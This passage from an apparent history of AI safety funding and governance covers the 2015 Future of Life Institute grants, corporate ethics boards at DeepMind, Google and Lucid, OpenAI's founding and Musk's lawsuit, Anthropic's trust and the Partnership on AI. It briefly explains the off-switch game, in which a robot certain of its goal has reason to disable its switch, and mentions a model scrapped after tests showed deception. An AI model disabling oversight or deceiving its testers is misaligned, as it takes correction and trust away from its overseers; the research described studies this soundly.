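Musk's gift came with the condition that the institute spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. All the projects were due to start in September 2015, and most applicants wanted the same amount each year. A dollar for a one-year project therefore used up a dollar of the first year's budget and left two dollars in later years that no project could claim. Suppose the panel had spent $500,000 on one-year projects and the rest of each year's budget on three-year projects. The total in millions of dollars would have been

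0.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 5,

which leaves $1 million of the $6 million unspent. The condition favoured long projects with small yearly budgets. Lempel helped to rework the budgets of about ten projects, and many applicants agreed to spread their work over a longer period. Open Philanthropy's own money did not carry the condition, so it made room for shorter projects.

The institute also limited overheads, which universities charge for buildings and administration, to 15% of direct costs. A project with $100,000 of direct costs could claim $115,000. At a university that normally adds 55%, the same work would cost a government funder $155,000. The cap let Musk's money fund more research, but it gave universities a reason to dislike the grants, and some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate the terms with their institution.

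The call had offered $100,000 to $500,000 per project, but the institute later advised finalists by email to ask for less. It told them to expect "a much higher success rate" at $250,000 than at $500,000, and another clear improvement at $100,000. In line with this advice, twelve of the panel's 37 awards were below $100,000 and only two exceeded $275,000.

For a new field, small grants had the advantage of reaching more people with the same money. But a full proposal takes about as much work for $100,000 as for $500,000, and several finalists told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might have contributed, and might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented (only one of the 37 titles mentions deep networks).

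Open Philanthropy did not get to ask people why they withdrew, so its explanation is a guess. Another possible explanation is that companies paid deep learning specialists high salaries. The research agenda probably mattered too, because much of it concerned mathematical proofs about software, which were hard to apply to neural networks.

The institute paid multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, and a committee could reduce or end the funding after reading each annual report. This protected donors from paying for failed work but made it harder for a professor to promise a student or new employee three years' salary. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had concluded that true multi-year grants would have been better.

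### What the money paid for

Judging by the titles, about 60% of the money went to computer science and about a quarter to policy and strategy. About 7% went to law, ethics and economics, and about 7% to education and conferences, each roughly half the share suggested in the call. None of the titles mentions discrimination or fairness.

Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley received $342,727, the second-largest grant after the policy centre's. It developed the research agenda's proposal that machines infer people's values from their behaviour. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) describes his method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's only purpose is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it does not know what they are, so it treats what the person does and says as evidence. It would therefore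 not take a request for everything to turn to gold as conclusive.

Russell's group used the same idea to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. Let U be the value to the person of the action the robot is planning, and let being switched off count as 0. The robot is unsure about U. If it acts without asking, it can expect the average value, E[U]. If it announces its plan and leaves the switch alone, a person who judges correctly will stop the action whenever U is negative, so the robot can expect E[max(U, 0)]. Since

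E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

the robot never loses by waiting. For example, if the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6. If the robot is certain that U is 10, both choices are worth 10, and even a small chance that the person will switch it off by mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch. The argument depends on the person judging well. The less reliable the person is, the weaker the robot's reason to wait.

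Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on a related weakness in methods for inferring preferences, which usually assume that people choose the best available action. But people procrastinate, act on impulse and plan badly, and a system that doesn't account for this will treat their mistakes as preferences. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for such errors, and planned to compare the preferences they inferred with what people said they wanted. Paul Christiano, a researcher at Berkeley, received $50,000 for a third approach, in which a system does what it predicts a human overseer would have decided if asked. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the difficulty is that this prediction may be wrong.

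Other projects dealt with more ordinary AI systems. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 to make AI systems explain their decisions to people. Vanian gave the example of a trading program that earns unusually high returns. Its owner could ask for its reasons and discover that it was trading illegally. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the AAAI, also received $200,000 to work on systems that recognise situations their designers did not foresee. Such a system would rule out unsafe actions before looking for the most useful one, and would ask people for help when unsure.

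The grants for economics were small. Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford, received $76,318 to study how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial. Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day meeting on AI and the future of work, which he planned to hold in Washington so that policymakers would come. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study "meaningful human control" of AI-driven weapons. The phrase was already common in the debate over banning such weapons, but a treaty would need to define it. The institute published its letter against autonomous weapons later that month.

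The largest award, $1.5 million or 22% of the total, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy led by Nick Bostrom. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that Bostrom's institute would become the world's largest working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. The field was so small that a grant of about £1 million over three years could have this effect.

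### Open Philanthropy's review of 2017

Open Philanthropy published the most detailed assessment of the competition, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), a year and a half after the projects began. The update reports the institute's figures of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, including workshops that grantees only attended. Open Philanthropy also sorted many of the projects by their likely value, mostly without naming them.

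| Open Philanthropy's judgement | Projects |
|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 |
| Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened otherwise | 9 |
| Policy and strategy projects it would probably not have funded, some of which might have happened anyway | 6 |
| Projects from the effective altruism community that might well have happened anyway | 8 |
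| The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme, judged valuable | 2 |

The first two rows contain 13 of the 37 projects, about a third. The organisation left at least eight projects unsorted, and it had low confidence in its judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth.

About eight projects were below the line for funding when it decided to give money. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these seemed to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. The panel might have funded some of the eight without the grant by cutting other awards. Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure that it had been worth his time.

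The review also considered the effect on American science agencies. Russell had argued that one of the NSF's calls should use wording similar to the institute's. If a public agency with a much larger budget took up the subject, that could matter more than all 37 grants. But an NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, so any influence may owe more to the letter than to the competition. Open Philanthropy thought a DARPA programme on explainable AI might also be connected, but it had no specific evidence.

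Above all, Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that researchers would describe a project as AI safety and then continue with work they would have done anyway. The institute had tried to prevent this. Open Philanthropy did not say how many of the 37 projects did it. If many did, the count of 43 papers overstates what the money added.

### Why the effect is hard to prove

Open Philanthropy's main aim was field-building, which means spending money and effort to create a research community (people, venues, jobs, legitimacy) and not only particular results. It admitted that success was hard to assess. Assessing it means estimating how the field would have developed without the competition. Deep learning was advancing quickly and public interest was already rising, so some researchers would have turned to safety anyway.

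A field also grows in ways other than publishing papers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological study, lists online community-building (which includes career advice), forecasting, and prize competitions. A count of the grantees' papers would not include a student who chose the subject because it now had grants and senior professors.

A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, and see which group was doing more safety research five years later. The panel's ranking would have made this possible, but the institute kept rejected proposals confidential. Even with that data, there were so few applicants near the cutoff that the test could have detected only a very large difference, and it would have left out people who never applied.

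The people who evaluated the competition were also close to those who ran it and those who won. Dewey, who had administered the grants, was by 2017 a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, and the review reports his opinions. The Future of Life Institute's staff read the review before publication. Open Philanthropy had disclosed many social ties in 2015. MIRI's executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and his predecessor by then worked for GiveWell. Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decisions, was a friend of Dewey's and had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

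The Future of Life Institute also had ties to grant recipients. Dewey was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, which led the largest award, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre that shared the award. Russell and Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova, who received the two largest project grants, sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board.

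These ties do not prove that the review was unfair. Russell and Rossi were leading researchers, and such a small field could hardly have found qualified people without ties for every role. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor established safety researchers. It was also fairly hard on its own circle, saying that the eight effective altruist projects might well have happened without the money. But nobody outside this circle has published a comparable assessment of the competition.

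### The grantees a decade later

Russell's work had the clearest follow-up. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, about 16 times his 2015 award. He still argues for machines that are uncertain about their goals, as he did in an interview reported in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). The headline of an October 2026 article about him in The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, suggests he has become more pessimistic about the whole enterprise. The article appeared a week after OpenAI scrapped a planned model because tests had shown it was deceptive.

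Christiano became one of the best-known researchers in AI safety. In 2017 he co-wrote an influential paper on training systems with human feedback, a method that companies later used for chatbots. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he warned in a November 2026 podcast interview that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year. His career shows how hard it is to credit a grant for later work, since he was already working on these problems when he applied for the $50,000.

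Bostrom's institute in Oxford closed in 2024, but policy research that began there continues at GovAI, now a separate organisation. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) dates its founding to ten years earlier, when the idea that AI would transform the world within decades was still "speculative". Amodei, the reviewer, now heads the AI company Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026.

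Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, later ran its own call for proposals on deep learning and recommended $15.7 million in grants, more than twice the 2015 total. One recipient was Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, whose $200,000 grant from the first competition was for studying AI threats to the financial system.

The 2015 competition was meant to draw university researchers into AI safety. Much of the field later grew up outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that it may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. Academics still apply when funding is available. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, the Alignment Project, a British-led fund launched in 2025, received more than 800 proposals for its first round and chose 60, or less than 8%.

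## Ethics boards inside companies: Google DeepMind, Lucid and their successors

The 2015 grants paid for research on safe AI but gave nobody a say in what companies built. Some people hoped to get that say through ethics boards, groups whose role in a company's ethical decisions ranges from giving advice to holding a binding veto. The best-known early example began as a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google.

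### DeepMind's condition

Google bought DeepMind on 26 January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the sale depended on Google forming an ethics committee, according to Android Authority. DeepMind also refused to let anyone use its technology for weapons or other military purposes. When the companies announced the sale, they did not confirm that the committee existed. The Guardian reported three years later that the public had learned of it from a leak to the news site The Information.

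DeepMind may have given up money to get the board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the company, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the highest and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board, though he said he had not been privy to the negotiations. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman pressed hardest for the board among DeepMind's leaders, according to *Book review*, a discussion of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company.

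Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that the promise had a legal basis. Before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior barristers in London. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that can perform intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. If DeepMind ever built AGI, an Ethics Board would control the core technology, and Google could not simply take it over. Hodson relied on an anonymous source for this, and DeepMind refused to answer questions about the agreement. Another source told him that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board.

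On this description, the board had a contract behind it, which few ethics boards have. But the contract covered a technology that did not exist, so it gave the board no control over anything Google was selling. The contract also put the founders in charge of overseeing their own invention. That makes much more sense as a way to protect DeepMind from Google than as a way to protect the public from both companies.

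### A secret board and its meeting at SpaceX

For years DeepMind would not say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. The Guardian asked repeatedly and got one answer on the record, at a press conference in January 2016, when Hassabis said the board was "progressing very well" and that its main purpose for the moment was to educate its members. That spring he described the members as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople and said their names would probably come out "shortly", according to an article quoted by the blog pbokelly (2016), but they did not.

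Nick Bostrom defended the secrecy. He told The Guardian that a board concerned with long-term questions should above all do its work well, and that he knew of no other small company that had persuaded a large buyer to agree to such a mechanism. Others asked why Google should choose the members. Suleyman said he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page the same question, according to Nature World News (2016).

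The board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson writes that Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman attended. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Suleyman warned of a public backlash if AI destroyed jobs, and that Schmidt and Page thought such worries were overblown. The meeting ended without a conclusion. According to Isaacson, it was the board's only meeting, and Musk left convinced that Google would accept no limit on its power.

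A single failed meeting is hard to reconcile with what Hassabis told reporters five months later. He may have been playing down the failure, or he may have meant a later board with different members. The original group could hardly have continued after December 2015, when Musk and Hoffman were named among the backers of a rival laboratory, OpenAI, because Google would have had to discuss its confidential plans with people funding its competitor.

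### Later attempts at independence

In 2016 DeepMind set up a more open panel to review its work with British hospitals. Its members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. Suleyman said the members would be unpaid, without contracts and free to speak in public. The panel was due to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. It could criticise but had no power to stop a project. In 2018 it warned that DeepMind's position in health care might give the company excessive monopoly power.

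That November Google announced its own health division and moved DeepMind's hospital software team into it. The panel that reviewed the team's work was independent and publicly known, but it closed after the reorganisation because DeepMind considered it unsuited to a global business.

DeepMind's leaders also wanted a different legal status for the whole laboratory. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years asking for a structure like a non-profit's, on the grounds that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that spring. In 2019, Hodson had attributed DeepMind's leverage to its researchers' loyalty to Hassabis and Google's need for those researchers and the good publicity they brought. That leverage kept the talks going but could not make Google give up control of a company it owned outright.

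Oversight at Google DeepMind is now internal. The company describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that works across teams, monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments (Google DeepMind, 2025). Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026. Google said he was moving to an expanded role in science and long-term strategy, but three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence.

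The condition about military use has not held either. In July 2026, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* discussed the resignation of Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the company. Turner said he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The commentary calls this a cautionary tale, since Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the understanding that nothing like it would happen. Neither side has published the terms of the sale, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke a binding promise or let an informal one lapse.

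### How the quarrel fed OpenAI

Musk had been watching DeepMind for years. According to *The control key* (2023), an account in Time magazine, Hassabis once told him that superintelligent machines belonged on Musk's list of threats to civilisation, and Musk promptly invested $5 million in the company to monitor its work. Within weeks he had told Page, then a close friend, about DeepMind.

The friendship ended in an argument about AI. Musk testified in 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. He said Page replied that it would be fine as long as the AI survived, then called him a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as saying that OpenAI exists because of that remark. He wanted the opposite of Google, by which he meant an open-source non-profit. This is only Musk's account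 of a private conversation, and he gave it while suing his former partners.

Emails released through the lawsuit and collected in *OpenAI Email Archives* support part of the story. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit. A month later he suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology when the right course was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

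These emails predate the SpaceX meeting by two months or more, so the failure of DeepMind's board cannot have given Musk and Altman the idea of a rival, although it may have made Musk keener. When Musk hosted the board meant to oversee DeepMind, he was already helping to plan its competitor. In November Altman and his colleagues were planning to raise $100 million. Musk said that would look hopeless beside the spending of Google and Facebook, told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give.

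On 20 November Altman proposed a safeguard stronger than anything an ethics board had at the time. OpenAI's bylaws would require its board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. In the same email he named himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever as the first directors, with two outsiders to join later, so most of the people with the veto would have been running or funding the project.

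OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Altman had heard that morning that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to his recruits, and he asked Musk to approve raises of $100,000 to $200,000 each. In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that releasing AI openly would not solve the safety problem and might make the danger worse. Sutskever conceded to his colleagues that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant sharing the benefits and not necessarily the science. Musk agreed. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

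DeepMind and OpenAI both had founders who feared that a single company or person would control a very powerful machine. DeepMind's ethics board was meant to address that fear by limiting the laboratory, while OpenAI's founders responded by creating a second laboratory. The two were competing for staff before OpenAI opened.

### Musk against OpenAI

The same fear divided OpenAI's founders in 2017. By that summer they had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing, more than a non-profit could raise. OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages from the negotiations over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold between 50% and 60% of the shares. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, he expected to have a quarter of the influence.

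Sutskever and co-founder Greg Brockman did not believe Musk's control would be temporary. They wrote to him on 20 September that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it made no sense to create a structure in which he could become a dictator. Musk broke off the talks within ten minutes. He left the board in February 2018, after proposing that OpenAI join his car company Tesla. In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm that limited investors' returns. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024.

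The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission to enrich themselves, with billions of dollars from Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that he sought as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's non-profit arm, not himself. He also wanted the court to remove both men and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. He argued on the stand that AI would be safe only in the hands of people who were not trying to make money from it, but acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

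OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk had known about the for-profit plans from the early years and objected only after ChatGPT made the company famous, according to Courthouse News. Altman testified that Musk had refused to put his promise to give up control in writing. When the other founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said something about passing it to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

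The two sides also disagreed about how much credit Musk deserved. He testified that he had given about $38 million in donations and rent, a small part of the $1 billion he first pledged. OpenAI said in a post, reported by Fortune (2024), that he had given less than $45 million and other donors had given more than $90 million. By those figures, Musk gave less than a third of the money, though he was the largest single backer in 2017.

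On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Both claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, failed because they were filed too late. The jurors therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had assisted in any breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff counted against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

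The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI followed its mission. The emails weaken Musk's claim that he insisted on a non-profit. In November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it, and in 2017 he had his wealth manager register a for-profit successor. But the emails do not show that OpenAI became the organisation its donors thought they were funding.

### Lucid's public panel

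Lucid, a small AI company in Austin, Texas, appointed the British barrister Kay Firth-Butterfield to lead an Ethics Advisory Panel in October 2014, nine months after Google bought DeepMind. Unlike DeepMind, Lucid made its panel public early on. By early 2017 the panel had six members, and The Guardian named two of them, Liz Gibbons of the children's agency Unicef and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, to show that other companies could disclose what DeepMind would not.

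Lucid's panel was advisory. Its members' names were public, so outsiders could judge their expertise and ask them questions, but Lucid did not have to follow their advice. Lucid also had much less at stake than Google. It never became a major AI company, so its panel never had to advise against a product worth billions of dollars.

Two people from the panel joined more prominent organisations in 2017. Firth-Butterfield went to the World Economic Forum to lead its work on AI, and Shanahan went to DeepMind. The field had few jobs, so an advisory panel at a small company was a useful place to gain experience, even if it had little effect on the company.

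### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, the Google lawyer who had attended the San Juan conference, announced Google's own public board, the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, the drone company head Dyan Gibbens, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

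Google employees immediately objected to James because of her statements on transgender rights and immigration, and more than 2,000 signed a petition for her removal. Some critics also objected to Gibbens, because staff had forced Google to give up a Pentagon drone project the year before. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew on 30 March. On 4 April Google told the news site Vox that the council "can't function as we wanted" and cancelled it, nine days after the announcement and before its first meeting.

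Google's defenders could say that a council without conservatives would not have represented the country whose laws the company had to follow. The employees answered that an ethics council should not weigh a person's right to equal treatment as one view among others. The argument over who belonged on the council left little room to ask what it could do. It could not stop a product and would see only what Google chose to show it, and Google could ignore the council no matter who its members were.

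A petition by Google's staff changed the company's behaviour in a few days, which the eight outside experts had no means of doing. This fits Belfield's argument that scarce, highly paid specialists could put pressure on their employers. But such pressure is unreliable, and people can lose their jobs for applying it, as Google showed soon afterwards when it dismissed two leading ethics researchers.

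### What gives a board power

A board's influence depends mostly on who appoints it, what it may see, whether it can stop anything, and whether it publishes. The table compares the boards above and two more recent arrangements on these four points.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it may see | Power to stop a project | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, 2014 | Google and DeepMind | Confidential company matters | Reported control of AGI, if DeepMind built it | Nothing |
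| Lucid's panel, 2014 | Lucid | Not disclosed | None; advice only | Members' names |
| DeepMind's health panel, 2016 | DeepMind | Its work with hospitals | None | Names and annual reports |
| Google's council, 2019 | Google | Topics Google brought to it | None | Names; a planned summary |
| Anthropic's trust, 2023 | Existing trustees | Mostly through the directors it elects | Indirect; it elects most of the board | Trustees' names |
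| Safety teams and auditors, 2026 | Each company | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | None announced | Not yet settled |

A company that chooses its own overseers can choose agreeable ones, and can dissolve the board when it becomes inconvenient, as Google did in 2019 within days of setting one up. Outsiders can also have conflicts of interest. Musk was formally independent of Google, but he was planning a competitor. A board needs rules on conflicts of interest as much as it needs independence, and those rules are hard to write when most of the people who understand the technology work for the companies, fund them or hope to start one.

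A company will show its plans more readily to people who promise to keep quiet, which was DeepMind's reason for secrecy, but the public then has to take the board's work on trust. The health panel suggests a workable compromise, in which members saw one area of the business and published their criticisms in a yearly report. The panel's end suggests the compromise is limited, because a body that can only publish depends on the company's willingness to keep it.

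A veto is the most valuable power an ethics board can have and the hardest to design. DeepMind's agreement would take effect only when AGI arrived, and people disagree about what would count as AGI, so whoever has the right to declare its arrival can delay the board's control indefinitely. A veto over specific decisions, such as the release of a model, avoids this problem. Altman's proposed 2015 bylaw came closer to that, although someone would still have had to judge which technologies might endanger humanity.

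Even full legal authority may not be enough for a board to control a company. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Former directors testified at the 2026 trial that they had acted over his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg. Employees protested, and he was back in five days. The board could see inside the company and had the right to remove him, which was its strongest power, but it could not run OpenAI without the staff. Employee opposition also defeated Google's council, though those employees objected that it was too conservative and had very different aims from the ones who brought Altman back.

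Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, has built its oversight into its share structure. It announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who had received $50,000 in the 2015 grants competition. The trustees choose their successors. According to Fortune's report on the company's October 2026 filing to go public, they may not directly hold company stock, and they elect a majority of Anthropic's board. The trust cannot veto a particular model, but a board majority can replace the chief executive who decides to release it.

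The filing also shows that Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of those directors. They keep it until fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but when Anthropic introduced the trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as protection against a badly run trust, but investors could also use it to remove a well-run trust that was costing them money.

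The trust improves on the earlier boards because its members do not depend on the company for their seats and their main power is a legal right. But it has the same weakness as OpenAI's board in 2023. If directors replaced a founder against the wishes of most employees, those employees might leave.

The newest arrangement covers more companies but is less demanding. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which had acquired Musk's xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors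 should check.

Listed companies also pay their own financial auditors, and scandals such as Enron's collapse in 2001 showed how easily this can make auditors too lenient. Governments responded with laws on auditors' independence, a regulator to inspect their work and prison sentences for false accounts. The 2026 accord has none of these so far. An AI auditor with access to a company's models could still learn far more than Lucid's panel or Google's council would have, and if the January standards require auditors to publish what they find, the results will be harder for companies to ignore.

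## The Partnership on AI, 2016 to 2026

On 28 September 2016 five competitors, Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft, announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, usually shortened to the Partnership on AI. The non-profit would work on ethics across the industry, whereas an ethics board deals with one company. It is a multistakeholder body, meaning that its members come from companies, universities and civil society.

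### Why competitors joined forces

eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* reports that the idea came out of about a year of conversations among the companies' research scientists. The first co-chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had led the 2009 AAAI panel, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had pressed for DeepMind's ethics board. *Partnership on AI* (Conn, 2016) lists the other leaders as Francesca Rossi of IBM, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon and Greg Corrado of Google.

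Horvitz's concern about neglected research was one motive. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, called for "new models of open collaboration and accountability". Parloff (2016), in the Fortune article *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, quoted Herbrich's hope to "improve customer trust" and thought the companies wanted at least partly to calm public fears about AI. A joint body could serve all of these aims. A company that adopts a costly precaution alone may lose customers to less careful rivals, but this risk is smaller if the rivals adopt it too. A scandal at one company can also make people distrust every company's AI.

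TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) reprints the founding announcement. The companies promised to publish research under an open licence, give non-corporate members half the seats on the board, and recommend best practices, though they did not promise to follow them. They said the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies."

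ITPro's *Tech giants form ‘ethical AI’ supergroup* noted that Apple and OpenAI were missing at the launch. Apple joined in January 2017, when the Partnership also appointed six trustees from outside the founding companies. Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* names them as Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Subbarao Kambhampati of the AAAI, Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation and the economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama. The new board planned to hold its first meeting on 3 February, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). Amodei could take a non-corporate seat because OpenAI was still a non-profit, although it was competing with the founders to build AI.

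### Members, money and working groups

The Partnership's first executive director, Terah Lyons, had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House. Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, explained to a congressional subcommittee how the organisation worked. It had more than 50 members by then, and over 120 of their staff had joined its first three working groups. One group studied jobs and the economy, another safety in fields such as health care and transport, and the third fairness, transparency and accountability. Each had two chairs, one from a company and one from a non-profit. All members accept eight "tenets". Most are very general, but one commits members to opposing AI that would violate international conventions or human rights.

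The board approves new members and the overall research strategy. Under the rules in the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, directors do not decide the content or results of individual projects, so a company's director should not be able to block an unwelcome report. Member companies make a yearly contribution. The Partnership treats its "primary" corporate funding as general support, which donors cannot reserve for particular projects. The word "primary" allows for exceptions, such as the research fellowship on diversity that DeepMind paid for in 2020.

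These rules make it harder for a company to buy a particular result, but a large donor still has influence because it can stop giving. In 2025, companies provided 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue and foundations 47%, according to its annual report. The Partnership's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) shows that it spent $8.0 million in 2023 and took in only $6.5 million. In 2024 it took in $9.0 million and spent $8.4 million. If companies gave the same share in 2024 as in 2025, they provided about $4.8 million, more than half of what the Partnership spent that year.

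The Partnership on AI's staff and members produce guidance for companies, recommendations to governments and academic papers. The *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) describes a typical mix of this work. In 2019 they proposed visa reforms to help AI researchers travel, helped with a contest to build software that detects fake videos, and worked on ABOUT ML, a project to standardise the documents that describe how a machine learning system should be used.

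### The synthetic media framework

The work on fake videos led to one of the Partnership's best-known products, its guidance on synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. In 2019 the Partnership set up a steering committee on AI and the media, made up of researchers, technologists and campaigners. It then planned a fellowship with First Draft, a non-profit that fought disinformation, on how platforms could tell viewers that someone had manipulated a video. On 27 February 2023 it launched a voluntary framework of recommended practices for organisations that build synthetic media tools, use them to make content or distribute the results.

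Supporters of the framework must submit a case study on how they applied it. The Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 16 published cases, including ones from OpenAI, Adobe, Meta (formerly Facebook), TikTok, the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS. The first set dealt with transparency, consent, and harmful and responsible uses. The second dealt with labels and other signals to audiences that AI has made or changed something, and the Partnership's staff used this set to write recommendations for policymakers. A final round in 2025 added Google and two civil society organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa. The American standards agency NIST cited the Partnership's work in three documents in 2024, one of them a draft on synthetic content.

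Writing a case study demands more of a company than signing a statement, because the company has to describe an actual decision in public. But supporters report on themselves and choose what to disclose. Better evidence would come from an outside count of how many AI-generated videos on a platform carried a label before and after the platform joined.

### The dispute over California's bail bill

In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10, which was meant to abolish cash bail. Courts would instead make more use of risk assessment tools, programs like COMPAS that score defendants. The law required the state's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the courts, to address bias in the tools. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council, writing that "there is room to impact this legislation".

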